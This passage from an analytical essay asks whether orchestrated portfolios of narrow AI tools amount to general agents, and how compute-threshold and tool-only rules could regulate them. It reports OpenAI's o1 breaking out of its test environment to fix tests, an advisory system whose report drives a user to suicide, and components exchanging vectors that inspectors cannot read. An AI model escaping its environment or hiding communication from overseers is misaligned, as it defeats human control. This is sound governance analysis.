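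An orchestrator doesn't fit this description neatly, because it has to act to get its data. The port's orchestrator requests a forecast, which affects which ships it needs to look up. Karnofsky allowed for this by suggesting that a tool could have a predetermined, safe set of simple actions for collecting data, and that people could give it more freedom as they gained experience. The port's three tools meet that condition, since looking up a ship's position changes nothing at sea, but a web browser doesn't, because an orchestrator can also use one to send messages or spend money. Whether a portfolio counts as tool AI therefore depends largely on what its tools can change.

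Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that "explain the result to the user" contains a hard problem, because someone has to specify what counts as a good explanation. In his example, borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and close, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. A system that chooses its reports by their effect on the user could do this without carrying out a plan itself.

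Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the advice. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but it based the recommendation on a search through billions of possible sequences. A harbour master can probably check a berthing order for four ships, but might have to trust one for 400.

His third objection was that most software doesn't wait for approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place their own orders, because asking a person usually isn't worth it. This is compatible with Karnofsky's claim that most software could run as a tool, but it makes it less likely that people would run it that way.

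*Tools want to become agents* adds that a planning tool has to consider all of its user's resources, including itself. If a harbour master asks how to handle tomorrow's storm, the port's orchestrator might suggest checking the forecast itself every ten minutes and moving the closing time if necessary. That is sensible advice, but if the harbour master follows it, the orchestrator will be acting as well as advising.

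### Gwern's argument, step by step

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that agents will beat tools at thinking as well as acting.

The argument about acting starts with speed. Suppose a closure decision takes 30 minutes, of which the software uses 10 and the harbour master's review takes 20. Even if the software became instantaneous, the decision would be only 1.5 times faster:

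30 ÷ 20 = 1.5

Any further gain has to come from the review, so the pressure to remove the reviewer grows as the software improves. Reviewers may also stop adding anything. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. By about 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

This part of the argument supports automation, but it doesn't show that a model should choose the steps, because a fixed workflow can also run without a person. In Microsoft's Azure system, the cheapest way to handle familiar incidents was to remove the language model as well. Speed also matters less at a port with 20 storms a year than in share trading.

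The argument about thinking starts with a short proof that an agent should never do worse than a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to only report its findings, and it should do better whenever acting helps. Gwern adds that for this to hold, the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

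The first condition matters in practice. In experiments by Su and colleagues, GPT-5 did slightly worse on Humanity's Last Exam with a large set of tools and models than with none, although it was free to ignore them. Orchestrator-8B, which had been trained to decide when to use the same set, did much better. So the proof applies to an agent that has learned to use its options well, and a port may not be able to buy such an agent.

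Gwern then argues that acting helps even when the task is only to answer a question. A system can choose which part of the input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to learn from, and which databases or programs to use. Suppose a simulator has 100 wind settings, and the port wants to find the lowest one at which boarding a ship becomes unsafe. Testing every setting takes 100 runs. If each run tests the middle of the remaining range, seven are enough, because seven yes-or-no results can distinguish 128 possibilities:

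2⁷ = 128

The later evidence supports this step best. In AgentOrch, every model was more accurate when it could choose each step based on the last result than when it had to write the whole workflow first. Coding agents that work in a simple loop also overtook fixed pipelines as models improved. But this flexibility isn't always an advantage. ECMWF's AI forecasting system, one of the best in its field, follows a fixed procedure that repeats the same calculation for every six hours of weather.

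The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because Gwern uses "agent" very broadly. A neural network that selects which part of a picture to examine has some agency in this sense. Evidence that such choices improve performance supports letting an orchestrator choose its next tool call, but it is weak evidence on whether the best systems will have lasting goals.

### Drexler's answer and Ngo's objections

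Drexler treats agents as one kind of product that AI services can supply, and thinks general ability can come from services with bounded tasks. In his example, a translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its task ends with the translated text. Training it for both quality and efficiency would reward it for spending all its computation on the translation, so broad knowledge wouldn't lead it to make long-term plans.

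He also expects competition to put less pressure on human control than Gwern does. Speed is often critical in tactical decisions, but quality matters more in strategic ones, and a system that could make an excellent decision could suggest it to a person instead. He thinks senior decision-makers will probably want to keep their authority. A port, for example, could let software adjust the berthing order every few minutes while the harbour master decides whether to close the port.

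In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler says the important change is that AI systems can coordinate by calling tools and passing work to specialists, and that the fashionable word "agentic" often obscures this. He suggests developers could limit what an orchestrator knows by filtering its training data, and give it access to outside knowledge only where it needs it. But he warns that an orchestrator with minimal abilities of its own could direct enormous AI resources. Orchestrator-8B, a small model that can call GPT-5, is a modest example.

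The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the 2019 proposal with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He was sympathetic to the idea that services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine well enough to compete with a unified agent.

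One difficulty is that many tasks don't divide easily. Ngo's example is his own review, which he could write only by keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. Experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that the effect of dividing work among several agents depends on the task. Performance got much better in financial analysis and much worse in Minecraft crafting. An orchestrator can avoid some of the problem by keeping the whole task in its own context and delegating only the parts that separate cleanly.

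Ngo also predicted that combining services for new tasks would require an "overseer" with a broad understanding of the world. That prediction has held up well, since changing the orchestrator shifted τ²-Bench scores by 60 points with a fixed set of mostly narrow tools. He was less sure that an overseer could be bounded in the way Drexler wanted, because learning to carry out and monitor complex plans would probably require arbitrarily long training episodes. So far, much shorter episodes have been enough to train useful orchestrators. Orchestrator-8B, for example, trained on attempts of at most 50 turns. Training an orchestrator to run a port for a whole season might require longer episodes.

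Ngo also argues that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, the company has no incentive to keep the chief executive. The separate services might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. They seem to disagree more about how strongly competition would push people to turn a portfolio into an agent with lasting goals than about whether this could happen.

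### Scoring the port

The word "agent" covers too much to settle this, so it helps to score systems on several scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four, each from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy** is 1 for a system that automates one task, 3 for one that does most of the work but needs a person for critical decisions, and 4 for one that can do everything alone in certain circumstances.
- **Efficacy** combines how much a system can change with how much its environment matters. A system with minor effects gets 1 in a simulation, 2 if it works through people and 3 if it acts on the physical world directly.
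- **Goal complexity** is 1 for a single goal pursued directly, 2 for a single goal that takes a complex sequence of actions, and 4 for breaking a goal into many subgoals and balancing them.
- **Generality** is 1 for a single speciality, 3 for several different domains and 5 for all human cognitive tasks.

The first two rows below are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scores. The others apply their definitions to the port's software, leaving out the staff.

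| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Port: duty officer runs each tool | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Port: fixed workflow recommends | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Port: orchestrator recommends | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Port: fixed workflow issues the closure notice | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
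| Port: orchestrator issues the closure notice | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Permission to close the port raises the autonomy and efficacy scores as much for the workflow as for the orchestrator. Replacing the workflow with an orchestrator raises the goal complexity and generality scores but doesn't change the other two. The workflow gets only 2 for goal complexity because its programmer, not the software, broke the problem into steps. A yes-or-no label would hide that a simple program with permission to close the port has more freedom to act than a sophisticated orchestrator that only gives advice.

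Some of these scores are debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published theirs in April 2025, and a current model might deserve a 4 for generality, which requires success in most domains of human cognitive work. What counts as part of the system matters even more. If the duty officer is included, the port that looks least general in the table is at least as general as the others.

The scheme is also weakest on goals, the point most in dispute. Its top level of goal complexity requires a system both to generate its own goals and to interpret underspecified ones. Any competent orchestrator can interpret some underspecified requests, such as "should we close tomorrow?", but that doesn't mean it generates its own goals. The scheme also has no scale for how long a system pursues a goal.

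### Breadth and lasting goals

The case for calling an orchestrated portfolio general rests on what it can do. If it completes an unfamiliar task, the user has no reason to care whether one model did the work or 20. The parts can also achieve more together than separately, as Liu, Luo and colleagues found when they trained a small model to coordinate others of about the same size.

This is a good argument, but it leaves out permissions. The customer assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* has a large language model as its orchestrator. That model could probably write a poem or plan a holiday, but the assistant can't, because its developers allow the model only a few kinds of action. So a portfolio is as general as its coordinator and tools together only if the harness lets the coordinator use its general abilities.

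The case against calling it an agent in the stronger sense is that breadth doesn't imply lasting goals, and Drexler is right about this for the basic design. In the basic tool-calling loop, the orchestrator stops once it has answered the harbour master, and nothing in the system keeps working on the port's safety overnight. A coordinator that set its own tasks might keep watching the weather or look for ways to reduce delays without being asked.

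However, changing that takes very little engineering. A timer could restart the loop every ten minutes, and a file could carry the orchestrator's notes from one run to the next. The system would then pursue one goal for the whole storm with the same model and tools as before, so testing the components separately wouldn't reveal the difference. The goal would still come from the harbour master and end with the storm. If the harbour master instead told the system to keep the port as profitable as possible, it would have to decide for itself what to work on, and the port would have a small version of Ngo's company without a chief executive.

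A short task doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is weak evidence of lasting goals, because o1 was still working on its assigned task, but it shows that a model can take steps nobody intended to finish a single bounded task. An orchestrator with a web browser and the port's passwords has far more opportunity to do that than one that can only read forecasts and ship positions.

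## Could a rule that permits only narrow tools exclude the general component?

Several groups that fear losing control of AI have proposed rules that would allow specialised AI but prevent or delay the most capable general systems. People sometimes call this "tools only", but three prominent proposals would also allow some general models. Each would let a port keep using a language model to coordinate its weather model, ship tracker and scheduler, although some would require a licence or prohibit training a new model.

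### What the proposals allow

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at the level of top human experts. He calls the alternative "Tool AI". In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he proposes hard caps of 10²⁷ operations (individual calculations) for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one.

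The essay's *Appendixes* sort systems below those caps by how many of the three properties they have to a strong degree. AlphaFold has one, because it matches experts at a single task. A language model that only routes work has generality, since it can do things nobody specifically trained it for, and it has autonomy if it runs long tasks without supervision. Its developer would have to register it and get a safety case approved, which is a documented argument that the risk of major harm is acceptably low. If the model can pass work to models that match human experts, the whole system arguably has all three properties. The requirements would then be much stricter, but the system would still be legal.

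Aguirre intends such a rule to exclude the general component. In *Engineering the future*, he recommends composite systems under strict human control, in which no component comes near AGI and only the whole is both highly general and highly capable. He cites Drexler's AI services as a model.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) for at least 20 years. In a brief for the UK, ControlAI proposes a regulator that would license developers of models above certain levels of compute and general intelligence. It would also ban abilities such as unauthorised replication and autonomous self-improvement. Training would require a licence from 10²⁵ operations, so a small routing model would probably not need one.

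The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticised. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each training run in person, and developers could use only techniques from an approved list. Below 10²², anyone could train a model without permission.

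The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the ban's threshold. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also lists industrial automation among the permitted narrow applications, and that category might cover a port's scheduler.

People could keep using models that already exist and train them further with up to 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues accept this because developers have released many models for download, and nobody could stop people using them. Prompting doesn't count as training, so a port could download a model, give it descriptions of three tools and have a working orchestrator without asking anyone's permission.

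The draft is less clear about whether researchers could keep improving orchestration. It encourages research on specific applications as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities, but its notes extend the restrictions to algorithms that models use at run time. Liu, Luo and colleagues, for example, trained a small model to coordinate others of its size, and a regulator could see work like this as an application or as a general advance.

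### How much compute does an orchestrator need?

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into making a prediction, and about four into working out how to adjust the parameter. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the model that Su and colleagues turned into Orchestrator-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

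The same formula gives rough figures for the models behind two other small orchestrators:

| Orchestrator | Underlying model | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRINITY | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| E3-Orch | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 18 trillion | 7.6 × 10²³ |
| Orchestrator-8B | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

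According to the law firm Freshfields, guidelines under the EU's AI Act generally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Qwen3-8B took 17 times the lower threshold and about a sixth of the higher one, so the EU would class it as an ordinary general-purpose model. Even the tiny model behind TRINITY is just over the lower threshold, though a lawyer might argue that it no longer generates language, since TRINITY discards its text.

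MIRI's draft would ban training Qwen3-8B again, but would not ban training the model behind E3-Orch. Turning an existing model into an orchestrator can take very little compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so two would need about two months. Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on two GPUs, so they would probably have stayed below the level that requires monitoring, unless inspectors also counted the compute used by the large models that the Conductor called during training.

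A much lower limit on training compute could separate some narrow tools from orchestrators. Aguirre points out that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, AlphaFold used about 2 × 10²⁰, which is 650 times less than the smallest model in the table used. A limit of 10²² operations would permit AlphaFold and rule out the models underlying all three orchestrators.

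However, the compute limit would be very hard to enforce. Anyone with 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could break it in just over a week. MIRI admits in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that authorities probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters of that size. The limit would also catch some narrow tools. Driving is nominally one task, but Aguirre notes that doing it safely requires extensive knowledge of the world. To exempt such tools, officials would have to judge whether each model was really narrow, which the limit is supposed to make unnecessary.

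Better algorithms would also weaken the limit over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. After three years at the slower rate, a model as capable as Qwen3-8B would no longer reach the EU's lower threshold:

1.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 6 × 10²²

Scher and colleagues included research restrictions in their draft partly to stop this.

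Limits on individual models also miss what many models can do together. Drexler gives the example of one model with 500 billion parameters and 100 models a tenth the size. If the large model trained on 10 trillion tokens and the small ones on 1 trillion each, training would take 3 × 10²⁵ operations for the large model and 3 × 10²³ for each small one. The EU would presume systemic risk only for the large model. MIRI's draft would ban the large model but could allow all 100 small ones.

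Aguirre's remedy is to count the training of every network that contributed to an answer. An answer that drew on all 100 small models would count as 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and one that drew on four as 1.2 × 10²⁴. A model trained on a larger model's output would also have the larger model's total added to its own. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models partly in this way. If the teacher was the 32-billion-parameter version, Qwen3-8B's total would rise to about 8.6 × 10²⁴. This closes a real gap, but somebody has to trace every contribution, and all these totals are far below Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷.

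*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls compute thresholds one of the best available ways to identify models that need further scrutiny. Such thresholds are less suited to deciding which systems are only tools.

### A general-purpose model inside another product

The AI Act regulates a model separately from the system built around it. A language model is still general-purpose after a logistics company builds it into a storm adviser. The model's developer has to document it, publish a summary of its training data and give the logistics company enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The company's duties depend mainly on what the adviser is for. If the adviser can serve a variety of purposes, it counts as a general-purpose AI system under the Act.

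The company could also take on a model developer's duties by modifying the model heavily. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the guidelines set the threshold at a third of the original training compute. For Qwen3-8B that is about 6 × 10²³ operations, probably far more than training an orchestrator from it would take. Models under free and open licences also have an exemption, but BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* says it doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The port's supplier might therefore get less documentation for Qwen3-8B than for a commercial model.

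The Act permits general-purpose models, so none of this excludes them from a portfolio. But a tools-only law could use the same approach and require companies to declare every model inside a product, even if they call the product a suite of specialised tools.

### Testing the whole system

A regulator could instead test what the finished system can do. MIRI objects to limits based on ability because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it might be too late to contain a dangerous one. This problem is serious for superintelligence but much smaller for a port's orchestrator.

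The main difficulty with orchestrators is that the result depends on which tools and permissions the system has when it is tested. The customer assistant built on Qwen3-235B can take only a few kinds of action, so it might pass as narrow. If its developers later loosened the harness's restrictions and connected 20 more tools, the same model would be running a much more general system.

Aguirre anticipates part of this problem in his exemptions from strict liability. To count as "passive", a system must have very little ability to act without people "even under modest modification". A "narrow" system must have a fixed, limited scope that its developers designed and trained it for. The customer assistant's design limits its scope, but Alibaba trained the underlying model for a huge range of tasks. If regulators focused on the training, they would exclude nearly every product that contains a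 language model, including one that uses the model mainly as an interface, as Maven may have done. If they focused on the design, they would admit many orchestrators whose harness restricts them.

A better test might give the system an unfamiliar tool with a description, as Hsieh and colleagues did, and class the system as general if it could use the tool. A developer could have the system classed as narrow by making the orchestrator refuse unfamiliar tools, but this would remove much of what makes the system general. The regulator would still have to check that nobody lifted the restriction after the test.

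### Limiting what a model may execute

Taken literally, a ban on language models executing actions would change nothing, because a model only writes text and the harness runs the tools. TRINITY's coordinator doesn't need to write text, because ordinary code acts on its ten scores. To have any effect, the rule would have to cover choosing a tool as well as running it, but it would then also exclude small learned routers that have little general ability.

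A more practical rule would restrict which tools the general model can use. A port's model could read forecasts and ship positions but not control a browser, run arbitrary code or issue a closure notice. This rule limits the harm the general component can do but doesn't exclude the component. The rule can still fail if someone connects the model's output to other software. If a fixed workflow automatically books pilots according to the model's berthing order, the model determines the bookings even though it isn't permitted to make them.

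Aguirre's cap on running speed wouldn't restrict a small orchestrator much. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, so the cap would allow about 60 million copies to run at once, each at 100 tokens a second.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler argues that limits on computing become less effective as training gets cheaper and orchestration makes better use of each model. He also warns that an orchestrator with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources, which is a particular problem for rules based only on the largest model. Regulators tend to assume a stable product, whereas an orchestrated system can gain or lose components at any time.

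But he also thinks these systems are easier to supervise than a single large model. When separate components communicate through defined interfaces, people can isolate a dangerous ability, restrict which components exchange data, and have models from different developers check each other. If the port's orchestrator requested passwords from the customs database, the request would appear in a log.

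Drexler's two claims are compatible, because dividing a system into parts can make dangerous abilities both harder to ban and easier to watch. But the second claim depends on the parts exchanging something people can read. Drexler expects models to move from text to vectors, lists of numbers that encode meaning, because vectors are more efficient. An inspector could then see that two components had communicated but might not know what information they had exchanged. Aguirre thinks human understanding should take priority over this kind of efficiency, but developers may not put it first unless a rule requires them to.

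Aguirre hopes that compute limits will make modular systems the more practical choice, while Drexler expects modular systems to undermine the limits. If both are right, a cap on large models would make orchestrators more common.

### General models at design time only

Another rule could let general models write workflows, such as the port's storm program, but not run them. This would exclude the general component more completely than the other rules, and an inspector could fairly easily check whether an installation complied.

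The rule's weak point is the boundary between designing a program and using it. Some orchestrators already write a new program for each request. If the port had a model rewrite its storm program every hour, the running program would contain no language model, but the model would still be making the decisions. Lawmakers could require a person to review each version, but that would slow responses to unfamiliar problems, which Azure's system still relies on agents to handle.

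Lawmakers would also have to decide which learned components could stay in the workflow, such as the small decision models that García-Carrasco and colleagues used. Choosing from a fixed list sounds narrow, but a model that picks one of 20 tools ten times in a row has about 10 trillion possible sequences to choose from:

20¹⁰ ≈ 10¹³

Existing proposals differ in how they would treat a model's design work. The ControlAI plan has a rule against AIs improving AIs. According to a reply in the comments on *A Narrow Path*, the rule covers systems found by optimisation, not code that people write. It is unclear whether the rule covers a storm program written by a language model, which is ordinary code that no person wrote. Aguirre's accounting traces an AI output back through every computation that could have changed it, stopping where a person made a significant change. Under that method, the model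 that wrote the program would seem to count towards the system's answers unless an engineer had substantially revised the code.

### Letting the model only advise

A general model could also remain as an adviser while people run the tools. Aguirre's Tool AI includes "passive oracles" of this kind. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues developed the idea much further in 2025, in a proposal called Scientist AI. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. When several theories fit the data, the system would weight them by probability instead of committing to one. It would have no goals of its own. If a harbour master asked whether gusts would pass 35 knots before 14:00, it might answer that the chance was 70%.

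Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an orchestrator's tool call ran, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the call would cause serious harm, and the system would block it if the chance was too high. This would make agents safer, but the system would still include the orchestrator.

Using Scientist AI only as an adviser removes the agent but not the general component, because answering questions on any subject takes a great deal of general ability. A short program could also turn it into an orchestrator by repeatedly asking it which tool call is most likely to help and then making that call. An advice-only rule therefore depends on people continuing to decide whether to act on each answer.

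The price is speed. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He thinks it is worth paying because people can still build more powerful systems later, whereas they might not recover from a disaster. For everyday work, the delay depends on which steps people have to carry out. Suppose a task takes ten tool calls, the model and tool need ten seconds for each, and a person needs a minute to review and run a call:

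```
the model's calls run automatically:      10 × 10        = 100 seconds
a person runs every call:                 10 × (10 + 60) = 700 seconds
a person runs only the final action:      10 × 10 + 60   = 160 seconds
```

A port with 20 storms a year can spare ten minutes of an officer's time for each one. At the same rate, a cloud company with 30,000 monthly incidents would need 5,000 staff hours a month, or about 31 full-time employees. If people ran only the last of the ten steps in each incident, the company would need 500 hours. This arrangement is close to Karnofsky's suggestion of a safe set of actions for collecting data, and it would make an advice-only rule much easier to follow. But the model would choose its own tool calls for the other nine steps, which would make it an orchestrator again.
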